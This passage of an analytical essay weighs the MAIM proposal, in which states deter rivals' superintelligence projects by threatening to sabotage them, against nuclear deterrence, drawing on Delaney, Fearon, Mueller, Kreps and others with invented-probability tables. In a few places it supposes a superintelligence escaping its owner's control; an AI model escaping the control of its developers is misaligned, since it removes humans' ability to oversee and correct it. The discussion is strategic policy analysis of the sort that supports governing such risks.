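MAIM requires that sabotage between nuclear powers stay below general war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, recommends an escalation ladder and talks between states to prevent uncontrolled escalation. It does not claim that fear of nuclear war would keep sabotage limited, but it is hard to see what else would. Strategists call the underlying logic the stability–instability paradox. When two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they feel freer to harm each other in smaller ways. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the paradox among the Cold War ideas that remain useful for thinking about AI and stability. MAIM fits this logic awkwardly, because the saboteur must be confident that the conflict will stay small while the target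 must fear that it will not.

The target must also refrain from answering with nuclear weapons. This condition is inferred, and one of Hendrycks and Khoja's own examples shows why it matters. To show that a vague threat can deter, they mention that American generals have suggested they would use nuclear force in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and an attack on one that also cut power to cities might come close to the generals' threshold. Building data centres in remote places, away from other important infrastructure, would reduce this danger.

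Physical strikes are harder to keep limited. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile attack that the United States would know was non-nuclear. American leaders might have less than half an hour to judge whether the incoming missiles were nuclear. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Even so, the two countries were at war by spring 2026.

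A state that is behind in AI also needs its nuclear arsenal to make its threats credible. This too is inferred, and Hendrycks and Khoja might reject it, because an anonymous cyberattack needs no arsenal behind it. But the victim may identify the attacker, and it could punish a state without nuclear weapons more severely than it could safely punish Russia. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out the case for MAIM, predicts that Vladimir Putin would not stand by during an American bid for superintelligence, although Russia has little chance of getting there first. Hendrycks and Khoja add that countries such as Russia might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, so it could hardly threaten such a war without nuclear weapons.

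### If deterrence would survive anyway

MAIM thus relies on nuclear deterrence while assuming that superintelligence might end it. A rival has the most reason to sabotage an AI project if it expects the project to make its own nuclear arsenal useless. If deterrence survives superintelligence, the rival's arsenal could still protect its territory and government, so it would lose much less by coming second.

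In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers two dangers that might justify drastic action: a rival suddenly acquiring decisive weapons, and AI shifting the global balance of power. He thinks neither is likely enough to warrant intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks, and he cites *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example of the claims he disputes.

How much this weakens the motive depends on how dangerous the sabotage is. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence would let a rival dominate the state considering sabotage, and *L* that state's loss if the rival did. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *e* the chance that it leads to nuclear war, and *C* the loss from that war. Sabotage is worth attempting if *spL* > *eC*, or *p* > *eC*/(*sL*). The table uses invented probabilities and sets *L* at 50 and *C* at 100.

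| Form of sabotage | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of nuclear war | Worth attempting if the chance of domination exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Covert physical sabotage | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A government that took the 30 per cent forecast on Metaculus as its estimate of *p* would attempt the first two but not the third. A government almost as confident as Fearon might attempt only a cyberattack. As a government becomes more confident in the survival thesis, it therefore loses its reason for the most severe sabotage well before it loses its reason for the mildest. The sabotage it would still attempt harms the target least, and so deters it least.

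Some motives for sabotage would remain even if nuclear deterrence were certain to survive. A government might fear that its rival would lose control of a superintelligence. Fearon's argument does not address this, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent agents. A government might also fear harms that nuclear weapons do not prevent, such as losing allies or slowly declining. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it ceases to be a great power, which could happen even if it kept all its missiles.

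A government may also not believe that nuclear deterrence will survive superintelligence. Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for deterrence than how close AI is or what it will do. If American leaders thought deterrence would survive and Chinese leaders thought it would not, the Americans would see their AI project as no threat to China's existence and an attack on the project as unprovoked.

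### Before and after superintelligence

MAIM's supporters can escape the contradiction by distinguishing two periods. Nuclear deterrence could be reliable until superintelligence arrives and doubtful afterwards. While its arsenal still worked, a rival could use it to prevent the development that might make it useless. The rival would not need proof that deterrence would fail. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, nobody can settle the question in advance, and a cautious government would have reason to act on the doubt.

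But the two periods may not have a clear boundary. Delaney observes that superintelligence has no single threshold, and that a country's advantage depends on the gap between its AI and its rivals'. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point with hypothetical capability levels. AI at level 30 might give its owner decisive superiority over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. Better surveillance and cyberattacks could also weaken the rival's nuclear deterrent before anyone had superintelligence, when the rival would need it most.

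An arsenal might equally stay useful for a while after superintelligence arrives. Pimpale allows two to five years to build the means for a disarming strike. During that period the rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation while it waited to see whether the leader began building thousands of interceptors. That makes the escape more secure, but it also weakens the case for sabotaging data centres early, because the rival could aim its threats at the weapons programme instead. The delay would not protect against software that finds launchers in existing data, and by the time the rival acted, the leader's AI might be good enough to defend the leader's projects against sabotage.

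Stakes would also rise on both sides as superintelligence came closer. By the earlier rule for a contest of nerves, a state should stand firm if the risk of nuclear war is below V/(V + C), where V is its gain if the rival yields and C is its loss in a nuclear war. Suppose C is 100 for both states. In an ordinary dispute where V is 10 for both, each would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent. If the leader expected superintelligence to bring it dominance and the rival expected to be subjugated, V might be 50 for both, and each would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. The weaker side could no longer count on caring more than its opponent, and both might run a large risk of nuclear war.

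The leader would also have a reason to stall. If it expected to be safe from retaliation within a year, it could agree to talks, dispute the terms of inspections and keep working. Its rival would know this and so would have a reason to strike before the talks produced anything. MAIM therefore depends on AI advancing at a moderate speed. Delaney points out that if AI advances too fast, the rival may not notice in time, and if it advances too slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage.

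### Delaney's three premises

Delaney's analysis shows how much has to go right for MAIM to work as its originators predict. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage, although the roles could be reversed or Russia could take China's place. His version of the argument has three premises:

1. China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
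2. China therefore sabotages American AI, delaying it by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney puts the first at about 70 per cent. A small lead could grow quickly once AI automated AI research, and a superintelligence that escaped American control would be just as bad for China. Chinese intelligence would probably follow American progress closely. Against this, he cites the survival thesis itself, since an incomplete disarming strike could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. He also reports that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might recognise the danger too late.

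Delaney puts the probability of the second premise at about 60 per cent, assuming the first is true. Because of the commitment problem, China would have little reason to believe an American promise of restraint. An AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments might make the promise credible, but Delaney doubts that Washington would accept that constraint. He adds that even a dominant United States might leave China alone if disempowering it would sacrifice too much trade or leave some risk to American cities.

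The second premise is open to doubt because China might fear retaliation, particularly if the United States had publicly promised it. China might also expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think theft would be hard to prevent. They rate AI companies' cybersecurity at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the most capable states. China would have less need to destroy a model it could steal, although it would have fewer chips than the United States to run it on.

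Delaney also puts the third premise at about 60 per cent. Avoiding nuclear war probably matters more to the American public than world dominance does. The United States could survive as a great power without dominance, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But the United States would be much more likely to escalate if China kept racing while sabotaging American projects. American leaders might also refuse to look weak, move their AI work to protected sites or assume that China was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" with little follow-through.

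Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. Nuclear deterrence affects them in different directions, because it gives China less to fear from superintelligence but makes the United States more cautious about war. The table compares Delaney's figures with invented ones for three views of deterrence, keeping the chance of sabotage the same for simplicity.

| | China expects to lose its power | China sabotages | The United States backs down | All three |
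|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimates | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Deterrence survives superintelligence | 30% | 60% | 70% | 13% |
| Deterrence holds until superintelligence, then fails | 90% | 60% | 70% | 38% |
| Deterrence weakens before superintelligence | 90% | 60% | 30% | 16% |

On these figures, MAIM is most likely to work if deterrence is strong now and everyone expects it to collapse later. It is less likely to work if they are confident that deterrence will last, or if they lose confidence in it early.

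### Red lines and poor visibility

Critics also doubt that states would know when to act. Delaney describes how the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own would be a clear enough red line, and that threats can work without precise limits. Delaney observes that Russia does not know exactly which aircraft or drone incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot, but that the uncertainty still restrains it.

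The proposed red line has become harder to locate. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from AI-assisted research, but such research can gradually become a recursion as people do less of the work. Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may already be in its early stages, given the importance of AI coding agents. Abecassis adds that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that states with good inspections could agree on an earlier limit if those projections proved wrong.

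Visibility is a more serious problem. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable. Anthropic, for example, knew of the weakness in internet cryptography at least a month before the public did, though a foreign intelligence service might have learned of it sooner.

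Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is secretly rushing to build superintelligence in a given year. Spies would detect a real attempt 90 per cent of the time, but would also report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none. There would then be a 4.5 per cent chance of a correct alarm and a 9.5 per cent chance of a false one, so about two in three alarms would be false. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn of premature attacks based on such errors.

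Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which they rightly say would frighten states even if no one had proposed MAIM. But a policy of sabotage also requires governments to prepare attacks and decide in advance when to launch them, which could make a mistaken attack more likely. Inspections would reduce such errors. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The more stable forms therefore answer the objection best, but they also require the most cooperation between rivals.

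Poor security would also make AI projects more visible to rivals, which puts MAIM in conflict with preventing the theft of models. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM over an American race to superintelligence might not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their projects and disrupt them without missiles. The same weakness would make it easier for terrorists and smaller states to steal dangerous models.

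### Self-defence or aggression

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance better, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their answer is persuasive when a weaker state tries to prevent a monopoly. But Mueller observes in his own paper that a state that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its lead. The same methods would then protect a monopoly, and the state could still call its attacks self-defence.

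Whether MAIM is desirable is a separate question from whether it will happen. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. People who think controlling superintelligence will require a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. People who think MAIM makes nuclear war likely, and expect such a war to be catastrophic for the long-term future, would prioritize avoiding escalation.

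Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not appear to have revised the proposal in 2026, but criticism continued. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states in a winner-takes-all race would consider losing their sovereignty worse than risking mutual destruction. The threat of destruction would then be "merely a baseline condition" and would not stop them from racing. This objection is strongest if superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. If it would not, states that lost the race would keep their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to risk destruction but also less reason to sabotage the winner.

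## Other policies that assume deterrence holds

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon concludes that a state would have less reason to race for AI if it would keep its sovereignty after losing. He says much of the policy debate starts from the question of what would happen if one state got AGI first and dominated the rest, and moves on to whether to race, strike first or negotiate limits. He thinks this starting point exaggerates the danger to a state with nuclear weapons, and that the prospect of coming second does not warrant "present-day panic".

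### Racing and pre-emption

Fearon's case against racing depends heavily on the survival thesis, because it assumes that second strikes would still work after a rival had superintelligence. The case against pre-emption assumes only that they work today. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, observes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government that launched such an attack because it feared losing its deterrent would risk the war that the deterrent is meant to prevent.

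Fearon still sees some reasons for governments to compete, such as the exposure of American forces in the western Pacific to Chinese missiles. He recommends protecting conventional missiles like nuclear ones, by dispersing them among submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and by investing in backup communications.

He would also give more attention to terrorists and other small groups that might use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction. The United States and the Soviet Union learned to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons, and he hopes the United States and China might cooperate against AI-designed pathogens. He expects this to be much harder, because the biological research involved can also bring enormous benefits and is difficult to monitor. An all-out race would presumably make cooperation even harder.

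### Fear of an impossible strike

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders could still start a war because of what they believe about AI. According to Mueller, leaders must first acquire a motive to attack and then decide that attacking is a good idea. False beliefs can affect both the motive and the decision.

Suppose an American superintelligence really has a 2 per cent chance of letting the United States dominate China. On the invented figures used earlier for sabotage, no form of attack would be worthwhile for China. But if Chinese leaders put the chance at 60 per cent, even missile strikes on American data centres would seem worthwhile. RAND (2018) similarly concluded, after workshops with AI and nuclear experts, that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do.

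Mueller therefore advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential to an insecure rival. He concedes that the American government has little influence over this compared with companies, which attract investment by making large claims. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also want officials to talk carefully about AI and nuclear weapons. But Mueller expects foreign governments to believe actions over words. Chinese leaders would give little weight to American assurances about China's deterrent while the United States was building Golden Dome.

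Mueller also cautions against assuming that China wants to stop American AI. China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend reviewing nuclear systems for weaknesses, keeping communication channels open for crises and bringing AI and nuclear experts together. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI experts do not understand nuclear deterrence and that nuclear experts do not necessarily follow AI breakthroughs. An AI researcher might think that finding 95 per cent of a rival's launchers is enough to disarm it, while a nuclear planner might underestimate how soon AI could find a flaw in a command network.

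The reviews and the joint work would be useful even if the survival thesis were wrong. Crisis channels depend more on the thesis, because a leader can wait for an answer only if he will not lose his arsenal in the meantime. A country with submarines at sea can take the time for a telephone call that a country with all its launchers in known garrisons might not risk.

### Mueller's three approaches

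Mueller distinguishes three approaches to discouraging a preventive attack on a country's AI. Such an attack could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies or researchers, using anything from malware to missiles.

| Approach | What a state might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Harden, hide or duplicate AI facilities; disable the rival's means of attack | Most costs come in advance, and the rival can attack whatever remains exposed |
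| Threaten and respond | Promise to retaliate | The rival may doubt the threat or expect to stay anonymous |
| Reassure and reward | Share technology; make AI projects more transparent | Either side can break its promises, and sharing may help the rival |

The second approach relies most on nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks they may do much to deter a large attack on American or Chinese AI, since leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Nuclear weapons do little to deter attacks too small or ambiguous to justify a nuclear response. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not deter an attack either, because a country losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI project to destroy a better one.

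Being able to trace an attack makes a threat of retaliation much stronger. If an attacker would lose 50 from retaliation but expects a 30 per cent chance of being identified, its expected loss is 15. Raising that chance to 90 per cent triples the expected loss to 45 without making the threatened retaliation any harsher.

Reassurance is meant to reduce a rival's motive for attacking. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing decisive defeat in the AI race might feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. The United States could try to reassure them by deliberately leaving its AI facilities vulnerable, an idea for which Mueller cites Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM. But that would conflict with fully protecting the facilities. Mueller is drawn to measures that avoid this conflict, such as better ways to trace attacks and backup facilities that threaten nobody.

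### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a US strategy centered on resilience. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to American security. Under Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they evolve, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

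The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. RAND analysts led by Albert Wohlstetter warned in the 1950s that American bombers concentrated at a few bases were an inviting target. Forces that could "ride out" an attack, meaning absorb it before responding, gave the Soviet Union less reason to strike first and American leaders less reason to fire early. Similarly, a country whose AI industry could recover from sabotage would be a less tempting target and would have less reason to attack a rival first.

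If an attack has a 60 per cent chance of disabling any one AI site, a project at a single site has a 60 per cent chance of being stopped. If the project is spread over five sites and can continue with any two, the chance falls to about 34 per cent, provided the attacks succeed or fail independently. If one stolen password opens all five sites, the chance rises back to 60 per cent.

Rideout works against MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage. China has less reason to fear a resilient American project if nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence. Otherwise, China might see that resilience as preparation for an unstoppable monopoly. Rideout also assumes that the United States can develop countermeasures before a rival's new weapons are ready, which is harder if AI advances in sudden leaps.

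### OpenAI's doubts about submarines

OpenAI's paper by Pruet and colleagues treats the future of submarine concealment as an open question rather than assuming that second-strike capability will survive. It gives high-temperature superconductors as one way AI might make submarines easier to detect. Superconductors are exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and ones that worked at higher temperatures would be more practical at sea. AI is beginning to help search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

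A better magnetic detector would probably not transform submarine hunting. Because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, even a thousandfold gain in sensitivity would extend the detector's range only from about 1 kilometre to 10. That would help an attacker who was already close to a submarine, but would leave most of an ocean unsearched unless the attacker could deploy a great many detectors.

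Pruet and colleagues also explain why the pace of AI progress matters for pre-emption. If AI's benefits grow gradually with computing power, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it expects to have time to respond. If crossing some threshold suddenly brings a decisive advantage, the same country may think it would lose less by attacking than by waiting. "Spiky" AI falls between these cases. It is extraordinary in a few fields, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary in others, so it could threaten a command network while leaving submarines safe.

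The paper mainly recommends research, especially large studies of how much frontier models speed up science. Current defence plans assume that science will advance at its historical rate, and Pruet and colleagues warn that this assumption seems cautious but is not. OpenAI has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but the warning is sound even for those who expect deterrence to last, because submarines ordered today will still be in service decades from now.

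### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps worries more about slow progress than about the sudden progress that concerns Pruet and colleagues. In her paper for the RAND collection, she argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and so assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. A faster and more open race would shorten the period before AGI. Once AGI arrived, it could help governments foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, making them less likely to start a war by mistake.

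Getting through an ambiguous period faster reduces the total risk of a major war only if speed doesn't raise the annual risk too much. If the period lasts 20 years and carries a 1 per cent annual risk, the total risk is about 18 per cent. Shortening it to five years cuts the total to about 5 per cent. But if racing raises the annual risk to 4 per cent, the total over those five years is again about 18 per cent.

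In the same collection, Miles Brundage writes that companies in a race cut corners, which is a reason to expect the annual risk to rise. In 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas in 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months. Faster development also gives a threatened country less time to hide its launchers or protect its command network, which weakens one of the main arguments that deterrence will survive.

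Openness may therefore matter more than speed in Kreps's proposal. She suggests that states could follow one another's progress through published test results, computing use and energy consumption, without seeing the models. She concedes that an open state might lose ground to a secretive one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, are more pessimistic about inspection. They argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that requires military AI to use distinctive hardware or verifiable watermarks.

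Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so even the faster race she considered could be slower than the one now under way. The early Cold War is also an imperfect precedent. By the late 1960s the two superpowers understood each other better, but both also had forces that could survive a first strike, which may explain much of the greater stability.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would be dangerous even if every fear of a disarming strike were unfounded. Such fears could still make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time for decisions. Because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, two countries might each believe that they would win a war.

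Rendall and colleagues worry most that the winner of the race would lose control of its superintelligence, a danger that nuclear deterrence between states does not protect against. They think Fearon discounts this danger because superintelligence is hard to conceive of, and they reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. The criticism is a little unfair, since Fearon takes no position on that danger. He still agrees with them that a panicked race would be a mistake.

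Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They recommend that the two countries research AI safety together and share what they learn about keeping AI under control. They cite as a precedent the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This proposal depends least on deterrence surviving, because neither country wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, whether or not their arsenals still deter. However, research that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to an attacker.

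### The price of a secure second strike

Fearon expects second strikes to survive only if states adapt their forces, and he warns that the resulting arms race could be dangerous as well as expensive. A government that relaxed because of his conclusion might neglect the adaptations that the conclusion depends on.

Building more weapons is the simplest response, but the number needed rises quickly as attacks become more effective. If an attack destroys a fraction *k* of a state's warheads, the state needs *S*/(1 − *k*) in total for *S* to survive. For 60 to survive, it needs 120 if the attack destroys half, 600 if nine-tenths and 6,000 if 99 per cent. China has about 600 warheads today, and 6,000 would be more than Russia's stockpile. If China built 6,000 and an American attack destroyed only half, 3,000 would survive. The United States could not be sure that China wanted them only for retaliation,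 and might build more of its own.

Dispersal needs fewer extra warheads but exposes warheads to accidents and theft. In the 1960s the United States kept armed bombers in the air so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them all. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium. The United States then ended the flights. Dispersal during a crisis can also look like preparation for an attack.

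Keeping nuclear weapons on higher alert lets a country launch them before they can be destroyed, but gives leaders less time to recognise a false alarm. Delegating launch authority creates further accident risks. For example, if a country faces a 0.2 per cent annual chance of a disarming attack, and higher alert cuts this to 0.05 per cent but adds a 0.1 per cent chance of accidental war, the combined risk falls to 0.15 per cent. If the original chance was only 0.05 per cent and higher alert cuts it to 0.01 per cent, the same accident risk brings the total to 0.11 per cent, more than double the original. Higher alert is therefore a poor choice for a government that agrees with Fearon that a disarming strike is unlikely.

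Small annual risks also accumulate. Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. At a constant annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in a century is about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent. Measures that keep second strikes secure but raise the annual risk could preserve deterrence against a deliberate attack and still make nuclear war more likely.

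The safest measures protect weapons without making them more useful for a first strike. Netting, decoys and backup communications mostly do this, and they give a rival little reason to build more warheads. Sending more submarines to sea is more ambiguous, because a submarine that can hide in distant waters can also approach an enemy's coast and cut the warning of an attack to a few minutes.
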